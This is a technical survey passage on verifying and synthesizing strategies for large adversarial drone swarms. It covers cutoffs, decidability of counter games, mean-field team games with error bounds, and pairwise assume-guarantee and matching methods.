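Another way to control a force of any size is to broadcast the same order to every unit. In *Controlling a population*, Bertrand, Dewaskar and colleagues (2018) study this for m identical agents with finitely many local states. They took the idea from experiments on yeast, in which researchers steer all the cells at once by changing the solution around them. An order may leave an agent with several possible next states, and an adversary picks one for each agent. The controller, who sees everything, has to bring all the agents into a target state at the same time. For Blue, this could mean getting every drone home even though Red can disturb how each one carries out its orders.

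If the controller can win with m agents, it can also win with fewer, by imagining that the missing ones copy agent 1. So it either wins for every m or wins only below some cutoff. In one example, the controller's first order lets the adversary scatter the agents over M states. The controller then has to name one of these states. Agents in that state are lost, and all the others reach the target. If there are fewer than M agents, at least one state is empty, and the controller wins by naming it. With M or more, the adversary can put an agent in every state, so M is the cutoff.

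The cutoff can be much larger than this, up to doubly exponential in the number of local states. A controller could then win at every size that anyone could build or simulate and still fail at some larger m. The algorithm tracks which local states agents may have moved between, without exact counts. This turns the problem into a single finite game, so there is no need to try sizes one by one. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

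A controller that wins for every finite number m of agents may still lose with infinitely many. Suppose an order splits the drones between two states. The controller can then send the drones in one state home, while the rest return to the start. If the adversary puts only one drone in that state each time, the controller still gets all m drones home after about 2m orders, but with infinitely many drones it would never finish. This difference matters when a distribution is used to model a large team. The zero-one abstraction gives false alarms for the same reason.

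Winning can also take too long to be practical. Bertrand and colleagues give a family of agents for which any strategy needs at least m^((s−2)/2) steps to win, where m is the number of agents and s is the number of local states. For 100 drones with 12 local states, that is 10^10 steps, so the recall would take over 30 years at ten steps a second.

Deciding whether the controller can succeed is still EXPTIME-complete when chance replaces the adversary. In *Optimally Controlling a Random Population* (2024), each agent responds at random, and the controller must gather all of them with probability 1. The cutoff can again be doubly exponential, and the paper leaves open whether it can be larger.

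### Two coalitions of any size

Logics such as ATL describe what a group can achieve whatever the others do, and their formulas normally list the group's members. In 2016, Kouvaros and Lomuscio proposed a version for systems of any size. Checking whether such systems satisfy a formula is undecidable in general, so their method covers only a restricted class of systems.

De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, refer to agents only by number. This gives a direct result on two opposed coalitions of any size. They write ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩ for the claim that C agents on one side have a joint strategy that works whatever N agents on the other side do. A formula can also range over the numbers:

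$$\forall y_2\;\exists y_1\;\; \langle\!\langle y_1, y_2 \rangle\!\rangle\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{captured}$$

In the example, the formula means that for any number y₂ of invaders, some number y₁ of defenders can hold a fortress forever. G stands for "at all times".

At each step every agent chooses an action, and the next state depends only on how many agents chose each action. The conditions for moving between states can include sums and comparisons of these counts. The model-checking algorithm translates the model-checking question into a statement of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition. A computer can always decide whether such a statement is true.

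The fortress has three gates and falls if the invaders overrun all three on the same night. Suppose they overrun a gate if it has fewer than two defenders, or if it has fewer than ten and the attackers outnumber them. Nine defenders, three to a gate, can hold out against 11 invaders, since the invaders would need four at each gate, or 12 in total. Ten defenders can hold out against any number of invaders by all standing at one gate.

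Here, knowing the number of invaders, N, doesn't help a fixed number of defenders, C. In a finite model, C defenders have only finitely many strategies that depend on the current state alone. If, for each N, at least one of these strategies works, then one of them works for arbitrarily large N. That strategy also works for every smaller N, because extra invaders can always stay idle, so it works for every N.

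This logic can express force ratios, which the zero-one abstraction couldn't. Suppose n Blue interceptors face m Red attackers, each interceptor can stop one attacker, and the site falls when more than r attackers get past. Blue can then hold the site exactly when m ≤ n + r, and the algorithm can confirm this for any given m and n.

The tradeoff is that agents have no local states. All agents share the model's finitely many global states, so it can't keep track of how many of 100 drones have fallen or run out of missiles. A formula can specify different numbers of agents for later steps, for example a fortress that faces more invaders each day, but whoever writes the formula sets those numbers, so they don't change with the fighting.

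Bérard, Bollig and colleagues (2019), in *Parameterized Synthesis for Fragments of First-Order Logic over Data Words*, give each agent an individual history. Some agents belong to the system, some to the environment, and some to both. The goal can specify how often an agent should perform each action, up to some limit, but not in what order. The question is whether the system can win for at least one choice of how many agents there are of each kind. For Blue, this means whether any number of drones would be enough.

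The question is decidable and has a cutoff if the environment can use only a fixed number of agents, but it is undecidable if both sides control the same unlimited set of agents. In the case closest to a swarm engagement, each side has its own unlimited set. Bérard and colleagues showed that this case has no cutoff but left open whether it is decidable. The lack of a cutoff is expected if the winner can depend on which side has more agents, because any pair of sizes can be increased to give either side more.

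### How a challenge replaces a zero test

A model that tracks losses in forces of any size needs a counter for the number of drones in each local state. The earlier sections used such counters, in the form of a Petri net or vector addition system, to check a fixed Blue program. In a game on a vector addition system, each control state belongs to one of two players, and that player chooses the next move. As before, no move can take a counter below zero.

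These games are undecidable with two or more counters. Abdulla, Mayr and colleagues (2013) note in *Solving Parity Games on Integer Vectors* that this holds even for simple goals such as avoiding a bad state. According to Sağlam and Zetzsche (2026) in *Infinite-state games with energy objectives beyond counters*, it also holds if a player only has to keep the game going forever.

Brázdil, Jančar and Kučera (2010), in *Reachability Games on Extended Vector Addition Systems with States*, prove undecidability by simulating a two-counter machine, as in the earlier proof for programs with absence tests. No rule in these games can test whether a counter is zero, but an opponent who can challenge a false claim has the same effect. In terms of an engagement, the argument goes as follows:

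1. The numbers of Red drones in sectors A and B are the two counters. Red carries out the machine's instructions and tries to reach the halt instruction, which is the bad state for Blue.
2. To add 1 to a counter, Red sends a drone into that sector.
3. To subtract 1, Red withdraws a drone. It can't do this if the sector is empty, so it can't pretend that a zero counter is positive.
4. To take the branch for zero, Red declares the sector clear. Blue can accept this or shoot at a Red drone in the sector. If there is one, Blue hits it and wins the game. If there is none, Blue has no target and must accept.

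Red loses the game if it makes a false declaration and Blue challenges it. Red can therefore force the bad state if the machine halts, and Blue has a winning strategy if the machine runs forever, so no algorithm can always tell who wins.

As in the earlier proof, the argument also works when Red has only m drones in reserve, so it is undecidable whether Blue can win for every m.

The result concerns the search for a Blue strategy. Checking a fixed program is still decidable if the program chooses each reply from the control state alone, because this is the Petri net problem described earlier. Abdulla and colleagues note that checking a vector addition system without a second player is decidable for many logics that describe single runs. The winning program in the proof, however, shoots exactly when the sector is occupied, which amounts to testing for absence. An earlier section showed that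 such a test can make even a fixed program undecidable to check.

A particular engagement may also be easier to solve than the general class of games it belongs to. Bertrand and colleagues point out that population control can be written as a game in which both players change the counters, and such games are undecidable in general. Their algorithm still solves population control in exponential time, because a controller who sends the same order to everyone can't set up arbitrary challenges.

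### What one-sided games leave out

In the proof, Red changes the counters by moving its drones, and Blue must also be able to change them by shooting one down. A game is single-sided if one player can change the counters and the other can change only the control state. Abdulla and colleagues show that these games are decidable. For the player who controls the counters, a larger starting value is never a disadvantage. That player's winning starting positions therefore have finitely many minimal elements, and an algorithm can compute them all.

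If Red is the player with the counters, the algorithm finds the smallest Red forces that can break through or shows that no Red force can. The result would be guaranteed for every m. But Blue could choose only among finitely many formations or orders, its fire could never reduce a counter, and its strength would have to fit into the finite control states.

Giving the counters to Blue makes the model more natural, because single-sided games are equivalent to energy games. In an energy game, either player's move may reduce a counter, and one player loses as soon as any counter falls below zero. The counters could be Blue's stocks of ready drones, missiles and charged batteries. Red's attacks use them up, and Blue loses when it can't meet a demand. The algorithm would then calculate the minimum stocks that Blue needs at the start. There may be several such minimums, for example one with more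 drones and fewer missiles than another. Checking whether a given starting stock is enough takes up to doubly exponential time. Deciding whether any finite stock would be enough is coNP-complete, which means roughly that a "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

The number of Red drones can't be one of these counters, because Blue would then lose if it destroyed more drones than the counter held, and would never benefit from Red running out. The modeler can instead limit Red through the control states, for instance by fixing the number of attack waves. Without such a limit, Red never runs out of drones, and if it can keep attacking, it will eventually exhaust any Blue stock that isn't resupplied.

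Brázdil and colleagues study a similar game in which Blue would lose whenever any stock reaches zero. Some moves can add an unlimited amount to a stock, as when a commander orders as many missiles as necessary. With one stock, the game takes polynomial time to solve. With two it takes exponential time, and each further stock adds another exponential to the bound. But if running out causes a loss only in certain control states, the game becomes undecidable with two stocks. So in the decidable version, Blue loses when it has no missiles left, even if no Red drone is within range.

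If the game has only one counter, both players can change it freely, and Abdulla and colleagues give the complexity of this case as PSPACE-complete. It would cover an engagement with no limit on the number of Red drones still waiting outside the area, as long as Blue's whole force and the Red drones already inside are few enough to list in the control states.

In all these counter games, each side has a single commander who sees everything, so a winning Blue strategy may depend on exact counts that no individual drone can observe.

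## Approximating two large teams by their distributions

In the counter games, the outcome can depend on whether a sector holds one drone or none, and the undecidability proofs rely on that precision. A different approach gives up this precision by recording only the fraction of each force in each local state and requiring small differences in these fractions to have small effects. The distribution of a very large team over its local states is called the mean field. In *Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams*, Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras (2023) apply this idea to two opposing teams and construct a Blue strategy whose expected result against the worst possible Red strategy is close to the best that Blue could guarantee. The gap shrinks as both teams grow.

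### A model in which only fractions matter

The game lasts a fixed number of steps, T. Blue has n identical drones and Red has m, each with finitely many local states. At every step, each drone chooses an action and then moves at random to its next local state. The transition probabilities can depend on the drone's own state and action and on the two empirical distributions, which give the fraction of each force in each local state. If 30 of 50 Blue drones are on patrol and 20 are in pursuit, Blue's distribution is 0.6 patrol and 0.4 pursuit. The probabilities can also depend on the ratio of the two force sizes, which the zero-one abstraction can't express.

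The two distributions also determine a reward at each step, for example the fraction of Red drones that haven't reached the defended site. Blue tries to maximize the expected total reward and Red tries to minimize it. Each drone sees its own local state and both distributions, but not the states of other individual drones.

Guan and colleagues illustrate the model with two nodes. Two Blue drones start at node 1, Red has one drone at each node, and the reward is the fraction of Blue drones at node 2. A Blue drone that tries to move there succeeds with probability

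$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{\text{Blue drones at node 1}-\text{Red drones at node 1}}{\text{all drones}}\right)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{2-1}{4}\right)=0.625.$$

If both drones try, both arrive with probability 0.39, exactly one arrives with probability 0.47, and neither does with probability 0.14. The expected reward is about 0.63.

Now suppose there are 1,000 Blue drones at node 1 and 500 Red drones at each node. Each Blue drone still arrives with probability 0.625, but chance has much less effect on the fraction that arrives. In 95% of cases, that fraction is within about three percentage points of 62.5%.

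### One coordinator for each team

With infinitely many drones, exactly 62.5% arrive. If all the drones of a force also follow the same strategy, its next distribution follows from a formula:

$$\mu_{t+1}(x')=\sum_{x}\mu_t(x)\sum_{u}\pi_t(u\mid x)\,f_t(x'\mid x,u,\mu_t,\nu_t).$$

Here μ and ν are Blue's and Red's distributions, π(u | x) is the probability that a Blue drone in local state x chooses action u, and f is the probability that it then enters state x′. Red's distribution follows a similar formula.

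The formula needs identical strategies because a distribution doesn't show which drone is where. Suppose drone 1 always moves from node 1 to node 2 and stays there, while drone 2 never moves. Starting with one drone at each node can then lead to two different distributions. If drone 1 starts at node 1, both drones end up at node 2. If drone 2 starts at node 1, neither moves.

Guan and colleagues then replace each team with a fictitious coordinator, who sees both distributions and gives the whole team one rule, such as "if on patrol, pursue with probability 0.3". A real fight doesn't need a coordinator, because all Blue drones see the same distributions and run the same program, so each can work out the current rule for itself. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) had already used one coordinator per team for more general games, in which the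 coordinators must track beliefs about what they can't see. In the infinite limit, the two distributions contain everything a coordinator needs.

The result is a two-player game, which Guan and colleagues solve backward from the last step by dynamic programming:

$$V_t(\mu,\nu)=r_t(\mu,\nu)+\max_{\mu'}\;\min_{\nu'}\;V_{t+1}(\mu',\nu').$$

V is the total reward that Blue can still guarantee, and r is the reward at the current step. The maximum is over the distributions that Blue can reach in one step, and the minimum is over those that Red can reach. Blue picks the distribution that gives the best result assuming Red makes the most damaging reply. Searching over distributions is easier than searching over rules because a distribution has fewer free probabilities. With five local states and three actions, it has four, compared with ten for a rule. A linear program then finds a rule that leads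 to the chosen distribution.

The amount of computation doesn't depend on n or m, so the method avoids the NEXP-completeness of general team problems, but it does depend heavily on the number of local states. Distributions vary continuously, so a computer has to divide them into a grid. Guan and colleagues used 500 bins for each team in their example with two local states. For each team, a grid with steps of 5% has one point for every way to divide 20 drones among the local states. With five local states, that gives about 10^8 pairs of distributions. With the 500 local states of the running example's map, it gives more than 10^71 pairs. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) describes this kind of discretization as intractable for large state spaces.

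### What the theorem guarantees

The strategy comes from a game with infinitely many drones in which each team follows a single rule. A real Red force is finite, and nothing obliges its drones to behave alike. The main theorem covers this case. Let V* be the best expected reward that Blue could guarantee in the finite game, even if it gave every drone a different program. If Blue uses the coordinator's strategy instead, then

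$$V^*-\frac{C}{\sqrt{\min(n,m)}}\;\le\;\text{Blue's expected reward against the worst Red strategy}\;\le\;V^*,$$

where C doesn't depend on the number of drones. Making both forces four times as large halves the possible loss.

The proof replaces Red's individual programs with their average. Suppose Red has 100 drones in reserve and has programmed 30 to advance and 70 to stay. Giving all 100 the same rule, to advance with probability 0.3, produces nearly the same distribution. More generally, averaging the choices of all drones in the same local state gives a rule that produces a distribution close to Red's actual one. The backward calculation already covers every such rule, so Red gains little from giving its drones different programs. Blue never has to compute the average, which is used only in the proof.

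In the theorem, each Red drone chooses its action based on its own state and the two distributions. The argument also seems to cover a Red commander who sees every unit and coordinates the Red drones by radio, because the averaging works for any set of actions they take.

A small Blue team can do much worse when all its drones follow the same rule. In one of Guan and colleagues' test games, Red drones try to cross from one node to another. Blue stops them all if exactly 1/√2 of its force, about 70.7%, is at its own node 1, and Red's chance of crossing rises as Blue's distribution moves away from this fraction. With three drones, all starting at node 1, Blue can't match the fraction exactly. If each drone stays with probability 0.707, as the coordinator's rule requires, a Red drone crosses with probability 0.518. If two drones always stay and the third always leaves, that probability falls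 to 0.016.

Guan and colleagues repeated the calculation for larger teams and reported that the loss shrinks as the theorem predicts. Their formulas give a crossing probability of about 0.02 for 100 Blue drones that all use the coordinator's rule, so in this game the loss falls faster than 1/√n.

The three drones could also draw lots to decide which one leaves, so that none has a special role in advance. This would link their choices, whereas the coordinator's rule has each drone choose independently. *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time, their Mean-Field Limits* (2024) reports a similar result for single teams. When the problem isn't convex, it proves only that some optimal policy treats the units interchangeably, not that there is an optimal policy in which they all independently follow the same rule.

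### Guarantees without an equilibrium

An equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a pair of strategies with which one side guarantees itself a certain value and the other side keeps it from getting more. Team games may not have one. Suppose Red attacks one of two gates, and Blue stops the attack only if both its drones are at that gate. If the drones choose their gates independently at random, Blue can guarantee at most a 1/4 chance of success. But Red can't hold Blue below 1/2, because Blue can send both drones to the gate Red is more likely to attack. If the drones share a secret coin toss, they can go to the same random gate, and Blue can guarantee 1/2. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) uses such shared randomness within each team to prove that equilibria exist.

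Guan and colleagues found that even with infinitely many drones, the outcome Blue can guarantee may differ from the limit Red can enforce. In their two-step example, Blue can guarantee that at least 52.98% of its force, in expectation, ends up at node 2, while Red can guarantee only that this share is at most 53.84%. The two values are equal if no drone affects another's movements and the reward is concave in Blue's distribution and convex in Red's. A worst-case guarantee for Blue needs only the lower value, so it doesn't require an equilibrium.

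In 2023, Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel studied a similar contest with continuous states and actions, which suit drones that can fly at any position and speed. According to Guan and colleagues, an equilibrium exists in that contest under certain conditions on what the players know. With infinitely large teams, all members of a team can use the same strategy. Large finite teams also don't need shared randomness to come close to an equilibrium. Guan and colleagues' discrete model has no general equilibrium, but its smoothness conditions let them calculate how fast the error shrinks.

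Much of the related work is about equilibria between teams whose interests aren't strictly opposed. *Mean-field games among teams* (2023) uses coordinators for such teams, and *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games* (2025) studies when equilibria exist between several large teams, each with one central player. In an equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the interests aren't strictly opposed, this condition doesn't protect Blue from a Red force that accepts its own losses to do more damage.

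### How large the error can be

For each step, Guan and colleagues bound the average difference between the real distribution and the one that the infinite model predicts. They measure it by total variation distance, which is the fraction of the force that would have to change state to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 to 1. For n units with k local states each, the average distance after one step is at most

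$$\frac{k}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

A lemma in the paper's appendix gives a smaller bound, ½√(k/n), when applied to the whole team at once:

| Local states | Units | Bound k/(2√n) | Bound ½√(k/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 100 | 25 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 25,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

For 100 drones on the running example's map, both upper bounds on the error are above 1, which is too large to be useful, but the real error may be much smaller. With 100 Blue drones at node 1 in the two-node example, the average error is about 0.04, while the bounds are 0.1 and 0.07. If every action has only one possible outcome and no drone randomizes, the error is zero.

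Errors can also build up, because each step starts from a distribution that is already slightly different from the predicted one. In the proof, an error with s steps left can change the final value by up to its size multiplied by

$$L_r\,(1+c+c^2+\dots+c^s),\qquad c=2+\tfrac12(L_f+L_g).$$

The constants L measure how strongly the reward and the two sides' movements respond to a change in the distributions. The multiplier c is at least 2, and it is 4 in a natural model where a drone's probabilities are averages of its pairwise interactions with all the others. With ten steps, ten local states on each side, c = 2 and a reward equal to the fraction of drones at a site, the proof guarantees a loss of at most 0.05 only if each side has over 600 billion drones. The smaller one-step bound still requires tens of billions per side.

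Part of this growth comes from the way the proof adds up errors. If drones don't affect each other's movements, a more careful calculation gives a bound that grows only with the square of the number of steps. In a fight, some of the growth is real, because a small early advantage in numbers can lead to a larger one later. For swarms of a few hundred drones, the theorem is a good reason to try the coordinator's strategy, but it doesn't give a useful worst-case figure.

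### Why the method can't promise that no drone gets through

The theorem requires the reward to be Lipschitz continuous in the distributions, meaning that the reward changes by at most a fixed constant times the change in the distributions. If b is the fraction of Red drones that reach the site, a reward of 1 − b meets this condition, because one extra Red drone at the site changes both the distribution and the reward by 1/m.

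Suppose the reward is 1 if no Red drone gets through and 0 otherwise. One drone still changes the distribution by only 1/m, but it can change the reward by 1. The ratio of these changes is m, which grows without limit, so no fixed constant bounds it. If property 3 allows r Red drones through, the same jump occurs when one more gets through. Property 1, that no Blue drone leaves its area, and property 2, that every surviving Blue drone gets the recall order, have the same problem.

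The infinite model can be completely wrong about discontinuous rewards. Guan and colleagues give an example in which Blue earns 1 if exactly 1/√3 of its force is at node 1, and 0 otherwise. An infinite team always earns 1, but a finite team of any size always earns 0, because 1/√3 is irrational and the fraction of a finite team at a node is always rational.

A property with some tolerance can meet the condition. Suppose Blue's designers can accept a breach by 5% of Red's force but not by 10%. They can set the reward to 1 up to 5% and decrease it linearly to 0 at 10%. Blue's expected reward is then a lower bound on the probability that fewer than 10% get through. The reward falls by 1 over a range of 0.05, so the constant is 20, and the possible loss in the theorem is 20 times as large as for the reward 1 − b. A narrower tolerance makes the constant larger, so the same accuracy requires more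 drones.

Even then, the guarantee covers the worst Red strategy in the model but gives only the expected reward, averaged over the chance events in the fight. The worst-case guarantees in the earlier sections hold however those events turn out. If Red has 1,000 drones and the expected breach is at most 1%, about ten might get through every time, or all 1,000 might get through in one fight out of 100. The average alone implies only that 10% or more get through in at most one fight in ten. For a site that a single drone can destroy, even an average of one drone in 1,000 would be far too many.

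### Where real swarms differ from the model

The theorem assumes identical units on each side. It can still cover a Blue force of 80 interceptors and 20 jammers if each drone's local state includes its permanent type, but this increases k and therefore the error bound. *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (2026) deals directly with a fixed number of unit types in a very large population, but that population is cooperative and has no opponent. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) groups differing players into several populations, but each player pursues its own reward instead of a team's.

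Units also influence each other only through the distributions, which limits the effect of any one drone. In the two-node example with 1,000 drones on each side, moving one more Red drone to node 1 lowers each Blue drone's chance of getting through by 0.00025, so on average 0.25 fewer Blue drones get through. A single jammer that cuts off Blue's radio would have a far larger effect, as would the loss of Blue's only command drone.

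For the same reason, the model can't represent a chain of relays in which it matters which drone Red destroys. *Linear-quadratic stochastic nonzero-sum differential games between graphon teams* (2025) allows for network structure by having the members of two teams interact through a graphon, a continuous description of a very large network. But it finds an equilibrium for teams with linear dynamics and separate goals, so it doesn't give Blue a worst-case guarantee.

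The smoothness condition also applies to the drones' movements. Suppose a Blue drone's chance of survival depends on the share of drones in its cell that are Red. If the Blue drone is alone, the arrival of one Red drone raises that share from 0 to 1/2, however large the forces are elsewhere. The two-node example avoids such jumps by dividing the difference in numbers by the total size of both forces.

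Chance events also have to be independent from drone to drone, so that good and bad luck cancel out over a large team. A gust of wind or a fault in shared software can affect every drone at once. If such an event decides whether Blue's move succeeds, either all 1,000 drones arrive or none do, and a larger force doesn't make the result more predictable. *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games* includes random disturbances that affect a whole team or all teams together, but its main subject is again equilibria.

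The fixed number of steps is the easiest assumption to defend, since batteries limit how long a fight can last. The hardest is that every Blue drone always knows how the whole Red force is distributed. Red has good reason to hide its drones or send decoys, and a Blue drone can see only part of the area.

### Learned strategies and estimated distributions

Jeloka and colleagues address both the computation required by dynamic programming and incomplete information. They train one neural network for each team by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy through repeated simulated games. Each network takes a drone's local state and the two distributions as input and chooses the drone's action. The network's size doesn't depend on the number of drones. The simulator uses finite teams, so training doesn't require solving the infinite model first.

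The proven loss is of order 1/√min(n, m) for an exact solution of the finite game in which all members of a team use the same policy. Training doesn't guarantee an exact solution, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to a trained network. In a population version of rock-paper-scissors, whose true value can be calculated as −1/3, the learned policies averaged −0.331.

Their battlefield game has 100 drones on each side. Blue tries to reach target cells, and Red tries to block or disable Blue's drones. The new method's Blue policy scored between 76 and 86 against five Red policies trained by different methods. It scored 76 against the new method's own Red policy, while the four other methods' Blue policies scored between 0 and 62 against that same Red policy. On an 8 × 8 grid, Blue learned to feint toward one target before turning to another, and Red learned to divide its force between two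 corridors. Drones that share one policy can therefore take different roles, depending on where they are.

These scores show that the policy does well against five particular opponents. Freezing the Blue policy and training new Red policies to beat it would be a stronger test, though still not a proof.

To handle limited vision, Jeloka and colleagues let drones observe nearby opponents and exchange estimates of the opposing distribution with their neighbors over several rounds. If every drone's estimate is within ε of the truth in total variation, the change in total reward is at most Kε plus a term of order 1/√min(n, m), where K is a constant. In their experiment, the average change was 4.56 with three rounds of communication, 4.97 with five and 4.53 with twelve. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so more communication had no clear effect on the average, but it made the results less variable.

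This bound compares the same pair of trained policies with exact and with estimated distributions, so it doesn't cover a Red force that changes its policy to exploit Blue's estimates. It also assumes that the estimates stay accurate to within ε, which Red could prevent with enough convincing decoys.

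## Guarantees built from single units and pairs

A mean-field strategy can handle very large forces because it gives up claims about individual drones. An engineer can instead prove many small claims, each about one or two drones, and combine them. Each proof stays the same size however many drones are flying, but only some claims about a fight follow from these small ones.

### The assume-guarantee rule

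Suppose Blue drone 1 must never leave its area, and drone 2 sometimes hands it a target to pursue. Checking the two programs together means exploring every combination of their states. Assume-guarantee reasoning checks them one at a time. Write ⟨E⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that M keeps the property P in any surroundings that keep E, and ⟨true⟩ if M needs no assumption. The simple rule is

$$\frac{\langle E\rangle\, M_1\,\langle P\rangle \qquad\quad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\,\langle E\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; M_1\parallel M_2\;\langle P\rangle}$$

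If the two claims above the line hold, so does the one below it. M₁ and M₂ are drones 1 and 2, M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two running together, and E could be the assumption that drone 2 never hands over a target outside drone 1's area. The engineer checks drone 1 under this assumption, then checks that drone 2's program satisfies it.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves by contradiction that the rule is sound for communicating programs. If some joint run violated P, drone 2's part of it would still satisfy E, because the second check covers everything drone 2 can do. Drone 1 would then have violated P in an environment that satisfies E, which the first check ruled out.

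The rule is also complete, because E can be a full description of M₂, though this saves the engineer no work. According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), a useful assumption must be much smaller than M₂ and still restrict M₁ enough for P to hold. Finding one by hand is hard, so much of the research is about finding assumptions automatically.

Often each drone depends on the other, and the proof has to go back and forth between them. One circular rule has three steps:

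1. Drone 2 keeps E₁ without any assumption.
2. Given E₁, drone 1 keeps E₂.
3. Given E₂, drone 2 keeps P.

*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) both give circular rules for systems that involve chance.

The guarantees for two drones can also depend directly on each other. Suppose each drone stays in its lane at the next step as long as the other has stayed in its lane so far. If both start in their lanes, neither can be the first to leave, so both stay there forever. The one-step delay is essential. If each drone is guaranteed only to relay the recall order eventually, provided that the other does, both can wait forever without violating either guarantee, so this kind of argument suits safety properties. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*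 (2025) cites an automated method for circular reasoning that Elkader, Grumberg and colleagues published in 2018.

These rules check fixed programs. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives similar rules for deciding whether a coalition has a winning strategy. Its method divides the coalition into parts and checks each part together with the modules around it. This often replaces one global model with several smaller ones, although the check is still PSPACE-complete in the size of the modules and assumptions.

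### Properties that split into units and pairs

The rules work best for a property that is a list of separate demands, each on one drone or on two:

$$\bigwedge_{i}\varphi_i\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i<j}\psi_{ij}$$

Property 1 has this form, with φᵢ meaning that drone i stays in its area. Separation also has this form, with ψᵢⱼ meaning that drones i and j never come closer than, say, two meters. The cloakroom rule that at most one robot may enter the amber zone also constrains pairs, since it means that no two robots are ever there together.

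Fifty Blue drones form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs with each other and 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs with the fifty Red drones. On the 100-cell grid, a pair has 500² = 250,000 states. Checking all 3,725 pairs covers about 930 million states, compared with about 10^270 for the whole fight. If all the drones of a force run the same program, one check for each of the two kinds of pair may be enough. These two checks cover 500,000 states for any n and m, provided that each allows every starting position.

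Each pair's proof still has to allow for what all the other drones might do to that pair. For example, three drones in a row might follow a rule that each moves directly away from any neighbor that gets too close. The rule works for either neighboring pair alone, but if the outer two drones both close in, the middle one can't move away from both. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) point out in *GCBF+*, a method for learning collision avoidance, that there may be no control input that satisfies all the pairwise conditions within a drone's physical limits. An engineer therefore has to prove that the conditions are compatible, as well as proving each one.

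Property 3, which allows at most r Red drones at the site, doesn't split this way. It can be written as a list of conditions, each saying that a particular group of r + 1 Red drones can't all reach the site, but with r = 10 and 50 Red drones there are about 37 billion such groups. Whether a particular group gets through also depends on how Blue's whole force has divided up the attackers.

### Assumptions about Blue and about Red

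Blue's designers can make sure that an assumption about a Blue neighbor holds. If the proof for drone 1 needs drone 2 to fly no faster than 10 meters per second, they can check drone 2's program and add a speed limit if it doesn't have one. For an assumption about Red, the second claim in the rule would require checking Red's program, which they don't have and can't change. They can only take the assumption E from the adversary model, so the result is the conditional claim ⟨E⟩ Blue ⟨P⟩.

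Red can also break assumptions about Blue. If each Blue drone passes on the recall order within one second, applying the simple rule to each link in turn proves that the order reaches the end of a chain of 11 drones within ten seconds. But the proof fails once Red shoots down a drone in the chain, even though every program still behaves as its designers proved it would.

In one scheme that Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison, two approaching drones each make half of the correction needed to stay apart. Near an obstacle, which won't move, a drone makes the whole correction. Zhang and colleagues criticize an earlier learned method for not distinguishing the two cases. A drone is overly cautious if it treats every neighbor as an obstacle, and it may crash if it leaves half of the correction to an obstacle. An approaching Red drone is worse than an obstacle because it can cancel Blue's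 correction.

In another of their comparisons, drones predicted their neighbors' movements by assuming constant velocity. The share that reached their goals without a collision dropped significantly as the area became more crowded, even though the neighbors weren't hostile. The drop was worst in a model where drones could change velocity instantly.

### From pairs to a bound on the whole fight

Pairwise proofs can still support some conclusions about property 3. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes* (Chen, Zhou and Tomlin, 2016) studies attackers who try to reach a target in a flat area with obstacles. A defender succeeds by capturing an attacker, which means getting within a fixed distance of it, or by delaying it forever. Players can move in any direction up to a top speed.

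Solving the full game directly is impractical even for small teams. Each player's position has two coordinates, so a game of four against four has 16 dimensions. A grid with 45 points in each dimension would have about 3 × 10^26 points. A game of one attacker against one defender has only four dimensions, which takes about 4 million points, and a laptop solved it in about 30 minutes. If top speed doesn't vary within either team, this one solution shows who wins in every pair.

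Chen and colleagues combine the results as follows:

1. Draw a point for each defender and each attacker.
2. Connect a defender to an attacker if the defender can stop that attacker whatever the attacker does.
3. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of connections in which no player appears twice.
4. Assign each matched defender to its attacker.

If the matching has q pairs, at most m − q of the m attackers get through. Each matched defender follows its winning strategy against its paired attacker and ignores every other unit. No other unit can interfere in this model, so all q matched attackers fail.

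Take three defenders and three attackers:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | can stop | can stop | – |
| D2 | – | can stop | – |
| D3 | – | can stop | – |

The best assignment sends D1 to A1 and D2 to A2, so at most one of the three attackers gets through. If D1 went after A2 instead, perhaps because A2 was nearer, nobody could stop A1, and two attackers might get through. No assignment can make three pairs, because every connection involves either D1 or A2, and each can be in only one pair.

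In a four-against-four example, Chen and colleagues solved each pair in full and found a matching of size 4, so no attacker gets through. A faster approximation, which may underestimate the defenders, gave a matching of size 3 from the same starting positions. A missing connection between a defender and an attacker may therefore mean only that the method couldn't prove that the defender wins.

The defenders can recalculate the matching during the game, and it never shrinks as long as every matched defender plays a winning move. In a simulated game, the matching grew from 3 pairs to 4 because the attackers followed fixed routes to the target instead of playing optimally.

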